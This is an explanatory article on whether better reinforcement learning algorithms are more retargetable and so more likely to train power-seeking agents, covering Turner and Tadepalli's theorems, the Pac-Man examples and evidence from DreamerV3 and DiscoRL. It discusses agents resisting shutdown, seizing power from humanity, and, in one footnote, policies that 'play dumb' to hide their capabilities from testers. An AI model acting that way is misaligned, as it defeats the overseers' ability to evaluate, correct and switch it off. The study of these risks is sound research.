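# Whether better reinforcement learning algorithms are more retargetable, and what that implies for power-seeking

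## The argument and the reinforcement learning behind it

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to act. The program tries actions and receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make rewarded actions more likely. Researchers have used these methods to build champion game-playing programs, and companies now use them to train language models.

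Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argued that a reinforcement learning method may be dangerous for the same reason it is useful. A useful method can train programs for many tasks, so changing the reward redirects it from one outcome to another, a property they call retargetability. They argued that if most outcomes take power to reach, a retargetable method will produce power-seeking programs for most choices of reward. Power here roughly means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

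### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 2 of a five-cell corridor. If the robot enters cell 1, which holds an off switch, it stays there for good. Each run lasts three moves, and on each move the robot can go left, go right or stay put.

The agent is the part of the robot that makes decisions, and the environment is everything else, including the off switch. A state is the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's cell and the number of moves left. The actions are the three moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a loop that is the same in every application. The agent observes the state and takes an action, the environment passes into a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The usual mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of each next state given the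 current state and action, the reward function, and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less.

A reward function assigns numbers to what happens. For example, it might give a robot 1 point for finishing in cell 5 and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses these numbers, instead of programming the robot to go to cell 5, in the hope that a program that earns a high total reward will also do the job. The idea that goals can be expressed this way is called the reward hypothesis. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent loses one point every time step, so the shortest route earns the highest total.

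The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. For the corridor a policy is just a table: in cell 2 go right, in cell 3 go right, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, scores a policy π by its value, the sum of rewards to expect when following it from a starting state:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value. In the corridor, always going right has value 1 and always staying put has value 0. Moving at random has value 1/27, because only one of the 27 possible sequences of three moves ends in cell 5; 14 of the others end at the off switch.

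Training has to turn the random policy into the good one. In one common kind of algorithm, the robot starts with a probability of 1/3 for each move, and most early runs earn nothing. Eventually a run reaches cell 5 by chance, and the algorithm raises the probability of the moves made on the way. If it raises "right" from 1/3 to 1/2 in each of cells 2, 3 and 4, the chance of success per run increases from 1/27 to 1/8, so the next success comes sooner and strengthens the same moves again. Before long the robot goes right every time. Other algorithms learn to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, or build a model of the environment and plan with it, but they too must learn what earns reward.

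Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown, and it can be much harder than the corridor example suggests. If the far end is twenty moves away and the robot has exactly twenty moves, only one of about 3.5 billion possible sequences succeeds. The reward function is still clear and the best policy is still simple ("go right"), but a robot that moves at random will almost never receive a reward, so the procedure has nothing to reinforce. A reward that arrives only after a long run of correct actions is called sparse.

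### The training process and the policy

A training process takes in a reward function and returns a policy, which takes in a state and returns an action. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing the two, because Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the policy it produces.

The table of moves for the robot that has learned to go right has no entry for reward, so the robot would still walk to cell 5 if the reward function were deleted. If we moved the reward of 1 from cell 5 to cell 1 and trained a new robot from scratch, the new robot would walk to the off switch. Moving the reward redirects the training process but doesn't change the first robot.

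In any single case, either retargetability or power-seeking can occur without the other. A perfectly retargetable process, with the reward on the off switch, produces a robot that turns itself off. A broken process that returns "always go right" whatever the reward produces a robot that avoids the switch. Any link between retargetability and power-seeking therefore has to be statistical, across many settings of the reward.

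Chance also affects the result of training within a single setting. If the robot moves at random for its first 20 runs, the probability that it never reaches cell 5 is (26/27)²⁰, or about 47 per cent. With 200 random runs, the probability falls to about one in 1,900. The same reward function can therefore produce different policies when training is repeated, so Turner and Tadepalli treat a training process as mapping each reward setting to a probability distribution over policies. Together with the environment and the starting state, this distribution determines the probability of each possible course of events.

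Textbooks often say that the agent "seeks to maximize" its reward. This is a convenient shorthand, and Turner and Tadepalli concede in a footnote that they too use "reward function" loosely to stand for a trained agent's goals. Strictly, reward changes the policy during training, and how the policy behaves in unfamiliar situations is a separate question.

### From basic drives to retargetable training

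The worry that AI systems will seek power is older than the theory of retargeting. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. On this view, a system with harmless goals could still behave harmfully.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the standard example. An agent with a future goal can usually do more to achieve it if it survives, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests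 an inner urge, and an action can serve many ends without one, as filing a tax return does for most people.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) said these arguments had so far been "purely philosophical" and built a mathematical model. They divided a toy universe into regions and gave an agent preferences about some of them. The agent has an incentive to take resources even from regions it is indifferent to, as long as it gains more resources than it uses to take them. They assumed, however, that the agent always carries out the best possible plan.

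Turner came to the subject while working on a more practical problem, how to stop an AI system from breaking things that nobody thought to tell it to protect. An earlier method of his penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. It worked in small experiments, but Turner told the podcast AXRP that he had no formal explanation of why protecting the ability to do random things should protect anything people care about. He wrote the next paper to find that explanation.

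*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) proves that in finite Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In these symmetries, the futures available after one choice include a copy of the futures available after the other, plus some extra. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of endings within reach, so for most reward functions the best policy is to stay alive.

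The theorem concerns optimal policies, which training rarely produces, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged. An example in their appendix shows how much this can matter. From one state, an astronomically large number of actions lead to the same place, and only two lead anywhere else. An optimal policy can use those two whenever doing so increases its reward. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find them, so it won't benefit from the extra options.

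In their 2022 NeurIPS paper, Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability. Even an agent that chooses the outcome with the lowest reward, which is about as far from optimal as possible, stays alive in Pac-Man for most reward functions. Avoiding the ghost leaves more outcomes open than being caught by it, so the worst outcome is more often one that requires staying alive. The implications of these theorems for real AI remain in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence, including formal ones, do not show that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

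### The argument in four premises

Turner and Tadepalli make their argument about reinforcement learning in four paragraphs of prose, under the heading "Better RL algorithms tend to be more retargetable". It can be set out as the following premises.

1. A good reinforcement learning algorithm can train agents for many different tasks.
2. Changing the reward can therefore redirect such an algorithm from one outcome to another.
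3. Redirecting it towards outcomes that are hard to reach takes exploration of a kind that most algorithms of 2022 lacked and that better ones will have.
4. Where most outcomes require power, a retargetable training process produces power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function.

*Conclusion:* sufficiently capable reinforcement learning will tend to train power-seeking agents.

Some of these steps are much better supported than others. The argument starts from the observation that an algorithm able to produce only room-cleaning policies would be a poor one. Turner and Tadepalli then write that being able to train for many tasks "suggests" retargetability. The verb is well chosen, because they do not derive retargetability from that ability. Their formal definition requires a fixed swap of reward values that works on every setting favouring the first outcome. An algorithm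 could learn many tasks and still fail this requirement for some of those settings.

They also use the premise about exploration to explain why the agents of 2022 were harmless. They argue that such an agent did not resist being switched off because its training could not discover the long and complicated series of actions that successful resistance would take. If they are right, the good behaviour of weak agents is poor evidence about strong ones. Their support comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse reward, where an algorithm that never gets out of the first room cannot be redirected to anything outside it. They describe their analysis of the game as semi-formal and put the detailed proofs for the simpler decision rules in an appendix. Their general claim, that increasingly impressive algorithms will be increasingly retargetable, goes beyond this game, and they label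 that step speculation.

The fourth premise is the mathematical one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n distinct swaps each redirect a process from a set of outcomes A to a set B, then among all the ways of reassigning the same reward values, at least n times as many lead to B as to A. In the corridor example, five different rewards can be assigned to the five cells in 120 ways. The off switch gets the highest reward in 24 of them and another cell does in the other 96. If a process reliably trains the robot to reach the cell with the highest reward, four times as many reward settings therefore keep the robot running as switch it off. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that the pattern holds for seven ways of choosing among outcomes, from picking the best to picking at random among those that are good enough. It also holds for any rule that depends only on expected utility, the probability-weighted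 average of how desirable the results are.

All of this depends on the process being retargetable. The count also weights every assignment of rewards equally, but designers do not choose reward functions at random, a point Turner and colleagues had made about their own theorem.

Turner and Tadepalli extend their argument to real agents in a passage that begins "Here is some speculation". They suggest that a highly trained agent may come to pursue goals represented inside it, and that different rewards would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. They also label as speculation the claim that agents whose goals conflict with human values would take power from humanity. They name cases in which their results give no cause for concern, such as an AI that shares human interests, or one whose training redirects only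 its immediate actions and not the final outcome. The theorems can therefore be applied only once someone has shown that a particular training process is retargetable over outcomes that matter. As evidence of this for large-scale reinforcement learning, the 2022 paper offers a plausibility argument and an example from one video game.

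## What it means for a training process to be retargetable

The idea of retargetability comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. Flint calls a physical system an "optimizing system" if it tends to end up in one of a small set of target configurations, from many starting points and despite disturbances along the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at about 1.414, but if they change the 2 in its formula to a 3, it arrives at about 1.732.

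Flint calls an optimizing system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. A robot moving a vase is retargetable because altering a few memory registers changes where the vase ends up. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, because someone would have to reshape the valley to send the ball elsewhere. A tree is an intermediate case. Someone could make it grow leaves of a different shape, but only by editing the genes in all of its cells at once.

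Turner adopted the idea but dropped the word "microscopic". The change can be physically large, as long as it alters only one input to the procedure that selects the policy, such as the reward function. Changing the reward function redirects only the next round of training, whereas Flint's robot stores its goal in memory, so editing that goal redirects the robot itself.

### One swap for every setting

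Turner and Tadepalli's formal definition covers any process with an adjustable parameter, θ. In reinforcement learning, θ is the reward function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the process leads to an outcome in A when the parameter is set to θ. A setting favours A over B if f(A | θ) is larger than f(B | θ).

A permutation φ reassigns the same values among the outcomes, producing the setting φ·θ. The orbit of θ contains every setting that permutations can produce from it. If ten outcomes all have different rewards, the orbit has 3,628,800 members. A sparse reward of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other nine has an orbit of only ten members, because exchanging two zeros changes nothing.

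A process is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every allowed setting θ,

$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta)\ \Longrightarrow\ f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

The same permutation must turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B. It is not enough for each of those settings to have some permuted variant that favours B. When the condition holds, at least as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A.

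### Pac-Man's three endings

In Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration, Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. Going left means death, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Suppose that these are the only possible outcomes, so A contains death and B contains the two fruits. The parameter is a utility function, a list of numbers for how desirable each outcome is, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest number. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0:

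| Death | Cherry | Apple | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Only the top two rows lead to death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns those rows into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and Pac-Man chooses the cherry. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple instead turns the original two rows into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10), and Pac-Man chooses the apple. Four different settings therefore lead to survival, compared with two that lead to death.

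In this example, the agent is retargetable from death to fruit but not from fruit to death. A permutation never maps two settings to the same one, so it cannot map the four settings that favour fruit into the two that favour death. A designer who wanted Pac-Man to die could still easily arrange it by giving death a utility of 10.

### From swaps to a count

Pac-Man has two useful swaps, and Turner and Tadepalli's stronger definition uses such extra swaps. A process is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions. Each permutation must turn every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B. The resulting settings must all be allowed. Two different permutations must never produce the same setting, even from different starting settings. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) summarises this more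 plainly by saying that multiple permutations of the rewards would change the choice from A to B.

Theorem 3.6, the paper's central result, states that in every orbit of an n-fold retargetable process, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. To prove this, suppose that k settings in the orbit favour A. The permutation φ₁ turns them into k different settings that favour B, and φ₂ turns the same original settings into k others that favour B. Together, the n permutations produce n × k distinct settings that favour B.

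The theorem needs the condition that the two swaps never produce the same setting. An example in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix, put in terms of the utilities above, describes an agent that dies under (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 5) and eats fruit under the other three settings. Both swaps still turn every fatal setting into a safe one. However, exchanging death and cherry turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0), and exchanging death and apple turns (0, 10, 5) into the same (5, 10, 0). Each safe setting is produced twice, so there are only three safe settings, the same number as fatal ones.

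The theorem also gives a minimum share of each orbit. Let b be the number of settings that favour B and t the number of ties. Since b is at least n × a, a is at most b/n, and therefore at most (b + t)/n. It follows that

$$\frac{b+t}{a+b+t}\ \ge\ \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The share is at least two thirds for n = 2, four fifths for n = 4, and 99.9 per cent for n = 1,000. It includes ties, so the share that strictly favours B can be much smaller. A setting that gives B a 51 per cent chance and A a 49 per cent chance counts the same as one that makes B certain. Treating the share as a probability requires assuming that every permutation of a reward function is equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) builds this symmetry into its random utility functions, whereas Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that human designers use judgement when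 they choose rewards.

### Which ways of choosing qualify

The Pac-Man agent above always picks the best outcome, but the count does not depend on that. Several other rules give the same kind of result:

- A minimizer picks the outcome with the lowest utility.
- A Boltzmann-rational chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is its utility and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. At T = 1, an outcome is about 148 times as probable as one whose utility is 5 points lower.
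- A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold.
- A best-of-k chooser draws k outcomes at random and takes the best of them.
- A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the outcomes, such as the best tenth.

For each of these rules, Pac-Man's chance of survival depends only on the utility of death, so each column of probabilities below covers two of the six settings. The final column counts how many settings favour survival, tie, or favour death. The rules in the bottom three rows ignore utilities.

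| Rule | Death = 10 | Death = 5 | Death = 0 | Survival / tie / death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Minimizer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Best of two draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Satisficer, threshold 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| Random outcome | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
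| Always death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| Always cherry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

In the caption to a similar table, Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the settings strictly favour survival under all four rules they show. This is a slip, because under the satisficer with a threshold of 3, only two settings strictly favour survival and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds for that rule because no setting favours death.

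The rules in the upper part of the table depend on the utilities but not on which outcomes have them, so if two outcomes swap utilities, they also swap probabilities. Suppose such a rule favours death under some setting, meaning that death is more probable than the cherry and the apple combined. If death and the cherry swap utilities, the cherry takes death's old probability and becomes more probable than the other two outcomes combined. The same is true of the apple if it swaps with death instead. Pac-Man is therefore more likely to survive than die after either swap. The two swaps always produce different settings, because the cherry and the apple cannot each be more probable than the other two outcomes combined. This gives n = 2 without assuming that the agent chooses well.

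The same reasoning applies to a rule that flips a coin to decide between Boltzmann choice and satisficing, and to one that picks the outcome whose utility is closest to 5.

For outcomes that involve chance, Turner and Tadepalli require B to contain n copies of A, which means roughly that n different swaps each turn the options in A into options in B without disturbing the other copies. It isn't enough for B to contain more options than A. Suppose, for example, that going right no longer guarantees Pac-Man a particular fruit. One route gives a 70 per cent chance of the cherry and a 30 per cent chance of the apple, and the other gives the reverse. Let the utilities of the cherry, the apple and death be 10, 8 and 0 in some order. When death has a utility of 8, the better gamble is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, so a maximizer chooses death, as it also does when death has a utility of 10. Four of the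 six settings now favour death, although there are two ways to survive and only one way to die.

A rule that always picks death fails the definition for a simpler reason: no change in the utilities affects it. Turner gives imitation learning as a similar, practical case. A program that learns to copy demonstrations has no reward function to permute, and its behaviour leans towards whatever the demonstrators did.

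### Retargetable does not mean steerable

As Turner and Tadepalli point out, even a rule that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random (bottom of the table) is retargetable from death to fruit. The definition requires a swap to work on every setting that favours death, and this rule has no such settings, so any swap will do. A rule that always picks the cherry passes for the same reason, even though nobody could get it to pick anything else.

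In ordinary language, a retargetable process sounds like one that a designer can steer. To steer it, the designer would need at least some settings that favour A and others that favour B. The maximizer meets this requirement, but the random rule and the two fixed rules do not.

A process can also be steerable without being retargetable. Suppose an agent is biased towards death and chooses a fruit only if the fruit's utility is more than 7 points higher than death's. If two fruits and death are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the agent survives only when death has 0. A designer who knows about the bias can still obtain either result, but four of the six assignments lead to death and only two to survival, and no permutation can map four different assignments onto two. A bias of this kind is one way an algorithm could learn many tasks and still fail the definition of retargetability.

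### A test for training processes

Turner had published a criterion for training processes in an essay that preceded the paper. Let u be a reward function over outcomes, and let f(A | u) be the probability that training on u produces a policy that leads to A. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, and that the swap φᵢ exchanges A with copy number i. The criterion is that for every reward function in some class, and for every one of the n swaps,

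$$f(A\mid u)\ \le\ f(\phi_i\cdot A\mid \phi_i\cdot u)$$

Suppose that training on some reward function produces policies that die 90 per cent of the time. If the rewards for death and the cherry are swapped, at least 90 per cent of the trained policies must go for the cherry. The same must hold for the apple when its reward is swapped with death's. When A and B cover everything that can happen and the copies do not overlap, the argument about majorities from the Pac-Man rules then applies, and at least n times as many reward settings favour B as favour A. The inequality allows the process to be biased towards B but not towards A.

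Turner worked through a case with three actions, each leading to a different state. The learner has 100 steps and mostly repeats the best action it has found. If it tries another action a tenth of the time, the chance that it never tries the one rewarded action is about 0.4 per cent by Turner's formula. When the reward moves to a different action, the learner also has a 99.6 per cent chance of finding it there, so the criterion holds. The 2022 paper proves a similar result, with n = 4, for a problem with five actions. The criterion fails in Turner's example with the astronomically large number of actions, because a reward that moves behind the two rare actions becomes almost impossible to find.

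Nobody can write down a formula for the policies that training a large neural network produces, but the criterion doesn't require one because it compares two frequencies. A researcher can train a hundred agents on one reward function and a hundred on its swapped version, then count where they end up. If 90 of the first group reach A but only 60 of the second reach its copy, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the process has failed the criterion for that swap.

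Turner suggested running such comparisons in simulation. If a simulated robot earns reward for moving along the x-axis, and the designers switch the reward to the y-axis, the newly trained policies should be near mirror images of the old ones. In Minecraft, designers could reward an agent for reaching a particular patch of the map, with every patch within a million blocks as a possible target. Turner expected weak training to produce agents that mill about near the start whatever the target. Because most of the targets are far away, strong training should produce agents that quickly tame a horse and travel through the Nether, where each block counts for eight in the ordinary world. Turner noted that the theorems do not yet strictly apply to Minecraft, where the agent sees only part of the world.

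Tests like these can cover only a sample of reward functions, while the criterion applies to a whole class, so they are more useful for ruling out retargetability as an explanation for power-seeking than for confirming it. Turner wrote that if a training process doesn't retarget easily for reasonable objectives, any tendency to seek power must have some other source. A footnote adds that trained policies could "play dumb" so that the process looks less retargetable than it is.

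### A cycle in the counting

In a comment on Turner's post announcing the paper on the Alignment Forum, a reader presented a counterexample. It isn't aimed at the theorem itself but at a natural way of reading it. If most settings favour X over Y, and most favour Y over Z, it seems that most should favour X over Z. The reader's example shows that this can fail. Dividing the numbers in the comment by six turns them into probabilities:

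| Option | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

The three settings form one orbit. X is more probable than Y in settings 2 and 3, Y is more probable than Z in settings 1 and 3, and Z is more probable than X in settings 1 and 2. Each option beats the next by two settings to one, and the order is circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. The process is therefore twofold retargetable from Y to X, from Z to Y and from X to Z (the comment reverses these directions).

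The example is correct, but it doesn't contradict Theorem 3.6, which compares only two sets at a time and holds for each of the three comparisons. The example does show that "most settings favour" doesn't rank options from least to most preferred. Turner replied that it was "a nice contribution" and agreed with the parts that could be checked in about ten minutes.

The reader proposed adding up each option's probabilities across the orbit instead of counting wins. In the example, every option then totals 1, and the cycle disappears. This version needs a stronger kind of retargetability, in which the swap turns any lead A has into a lead at least as large for B. The reader later found that the original count never produces cycles when the function takes only the values 0 and 1, as it does for rules that choose one outcome with certainty.

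Rules that treat all outcomes alike cannot produce such a cycle among Pac-Man's three endings either. Swapping the utilities of any two endings also swaps their probabilities, so each beats the other in equally many settings. A real training process is partly random and may learn some outcomes more easily than others, so neither condition rules out a cycle there. Anyone applying the theorem to such a process should compare A and B directly, not through a chain of intermediate sets.

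### What "more retargetable" could mean

Turner and Tadepalli expect impressive algorithms to be "increasingly retargetable", but their definition gives only a yes or no, or a number n, for a particular A, a particular B and a particular class of reward functions. It has no scale for "increasingly", so the phrase could mean at least three things.

"More retargetable" could mean a larger n. In the five-cell corridor, suppose a weak algorithm discovers only cells 1, 2 and 3 and reliably sends the robot to whichever has the highest reward. Of the 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the cells, 40 then send the robot to the off switch in cell 1 and 80 keep it running, so n = 2. An algorithm that discovers all five cells gives the earlier count of 24 against 96, so n = 4. Better exploration increases n here only because both new cells belong to B. If the new cells had contained off switches,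 n would have fallen.

However, n is a poor measure of quality. In the Pac-Man example, a maximizer has the same n as the much less reliable best-of-two rule. The random rule does better than both, because no setting favours death and so every value of n works. Moving from random choice of an outcome to perfect maximization reduces the number of settings that favour survival from six to four. But weak reinforcement learning agents seldom resemble the random rule, since reaching a randomly chosen ending takes skill. An agent that presses buttons at random in Pac-Man usually dies early, so it is closer to the rule that always picks death. Improvement from that rule raises the number of settings that favour survival from zero to four.

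On a second reading, a more retargetable algorithm is one that can be retargeted between more pairs of outcome sets. This comparison makes sense only if we exclude empty cases, where no setting favours the outcome that the algorithm is to be retargeted away from. The weak corridor algorithm can then redirect the robot between any two of three cells, which gives six ordered pairs. The strong one can redirect it between any two of five cells, which gives twenty pairs, including the original six. Two algorithms that have each mastered a different part of an environment may not be comparable in this way.

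Finally, an algorithm could be more retargetable because it works for a wider class of reward functions. Designers often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards for partial progress, to lead an agent towards something it would not find by itself. An algorithm that depends on shaping is retargetable only over reward functions that provide it, and the swapped versions have to provide it too. Turner observed that the less shaping an algorithm needs, the larger the class of reward functions that can meet the training criterion. This reading is the closest to what engineers mean by a better algorithm. It also suggests a fair comparison, in which researchers hold A and B fixed, remove the shaping rewards a few at a time, and see how long each algorithm continues to pass the test.

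## Whether a good algorithm must be able to learn many tasks

The first premise is that a good algorithm can train agents for many tasks or, as Turner and Tadepalli put it, is "relatively task-agnostic". Recent results support this fairly well. Inferring retargetability from it is harder to defend, because the tasks that people want an algorithm to learn are a tiny and unusual sample of the rewards counted in the theorems.

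### One algorithm, many agents

An algorithm is task-agnostic if it can train agents for many different tasks when only the reward changes. Suppose an engineer trains a simulated kitchen robot with a reward for washing dishes, then retrains it from scratch with a reward for chopping onions. If both runs succeed, the algorithm can handle both tasks, although neither agent can do the other's task.

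A single agent that does many tasks is general in another way. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gato, one model fitted to expert demonstrations of multiple tasks, which cannot improve by itself. Gato learned its tasks from those demonstrations, so it had no reward that anyone could change. An agent that can wash dishes may also learn to wash windows faster than a beginner would, but an algorithm can be task-agnostic without allowing such transfer of skill, as when it starts every agent from scratch.

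### Why breadth is useful

Applying a reinforcement learning algorithm to a new kind of task usually takes expertise, experiments and computing power, because engineers have to adjust settings such as the learning rate. Hafner and colleagues point out that this tuning may be unaffordable when each training run is expensive. An algorithm that works without adjustment is therefore valuable even to someone with only one task, if nobody has built a specialised algorithm for it.

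Breadth is also part of a well-known definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and summed up their common core as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, which *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) restates, gives an agent π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

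Here V is the total reward the agent earns in environment μ, capped below 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent that excels in a single 20-bit environment and earns nothing elsewhere scores less than one millionth.

Like animal psychologists who use food, Legg and Hutter used rewards because nobody can explain the goal to the subject. They noted a drawback: a low score may mean either that the subject could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was. They also held that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while intelligence is the ability to adapt quickly. Their measure is therefore better suited to a learning process than to a finished policy.

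A definition can't settle which algorithms engineers will find most useful, however, and Legg and Hutter's gives more weight to simpler environments, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains as an application of Occam's razor. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Turner and Tadepalli's count has no such weighting, so an algorithm that scores high on Legg and Hutter's measure won't necessarily succeed on most of an orbit.

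### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

The best evidence that one algorithm can be both broad and good comes from Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3, which trains three neural networks together. A world model learns to predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. A critic estimates how much reward will follow from each predicted situation, and an actor learns to choose actions that lead to the situations with the highest estimates. The actor learns from sequences of up to 16 steps predicted by the world model, while the agent continues to collect real experience.

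Using the same settings across tasks is difficult because one game may give thousands of points and another a single point. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a logarithm, turning 1,000 into about 6.9 and 1 into about 0.7. It also divides total rewards by their usual range if that range is large. It doesn't scale up small rewards, because that would amplify noise when rewards are sparse.

Hafner and colleagues ran the algorithm on eight sets of tasks and compared it with specialised algorithms:

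| Benchmark | Tasks | DreamerV3 against specialised algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | better |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | better |
| DMLab, three-dimensional tasks | 30 | better, with a tenth of the data |
| Atari, 400,000 frames | 26 | behind EfficientZero, ahead of the others |
| Robot control from sensor readings | 20 | about equal |
| Robot control from images | the same 20 | better |
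| BSuite, tests of memory, exploration and other abilities | 23 | better |
| Minecraft diamonds | 1 | the only one to find a diamond |

DreamerV3 also beat PPO, a standard general-purpose algorithm, on every benchmark. Each algorithm's settings stayed fixed across benchmarks, except that the researchers chose how often DreamerV3 reused old experience to suit each benchmark's budget.

In Minecraft, a player must obtain several tools and materials before mining a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations, and each run used one graphics processor for nine days. Scientific American (2025) reports that DreamerV3 needed around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) also notes that DreamerV3 completes the diamond task only occasionally.

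The researchers made the task easier in two ways. Breaking a block normally requires holding down a button for hundreds of steps, which an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰, so they made blocks break faster. They also gave the agent one point for each of 12 milestones, from a log to the diamond. Faster block-breaking would help with almost any goal in Minecraft, while the milestone points help only with goals that require some of the same milestones.

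For the first premise, this is strong evidence that an algorithm can learn many tasks without losing much performance. It is weaker evidence about retargetability, because most of the comparisons change the environment along with the reward. Each of the 57 Atari games has its own rules, and nobody changed the reward within a game. The robot tasks are a better test of retargetability, since some of them use the same simulated body with different rewards, such as rewards for standing, walking and running.

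One of Hafner and colleagues' experiments suggests that DreamerV3 could cope with changed rewards. When they stopped different learning signals from shaping the world model, they found that the algorithm depends mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on predicting rewards. It can learn to reconstruct observations wherever the designers put the reward, although the reward still affects which places the agent visits and therefore what it can learn about.

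### A learning rule found by machine

People designed DreamerV3, but *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method in which a computer searches for the rule by which agents learn. A neural network called the meta-network receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network starts out random. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn using the same meta-network. The system then estimates which small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, makes that change, and repeats the process.

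The researchers first used the 57 Atari games to produce a rule called Disco57, which they tested on ProcGen and DMLab. They then added the 46 ProcGen and DMLab tasks to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The agents in these tests learned from scratch, so the learning rule carried over, not skill at any particular game. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and worked in unseen environments with very different observations and actions. Its performance rose with the number and diversity of the environments used in the search.

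An earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already searched for a whole learning rule. It found one using simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule also worked on Atari games. Lehman (2025), in a commentary on the new work, wrote that its success on unfamiliar tasks set it apart from previous research. Lehman also observed that the human-designed meta-network limits which algorithms the search can find and effectively rules out radically new kinds of reinforcement learning.

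The search selected rules for their performance across many games, so the winner's breadth is unsurprising. The experiment shows that such selection can produce a rule that also works on games not used in the search. It doesn't show that a rule selected for one game would do worse at that game than the broad rule, which would have to be true if breadth were strictly necessary for quality.

In late 2026, researchers were still testing how far this breadth extends. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applies Disco103 to cooperative tasks where a teammate is also learning, so the agent's situation keeps changing in a way it did not in the single-player games used to train the rule. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained a rule on sixteen randomly generated neural environments instead of human-made games, but it remains unclear whether longer training would make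 such a rule competitive.

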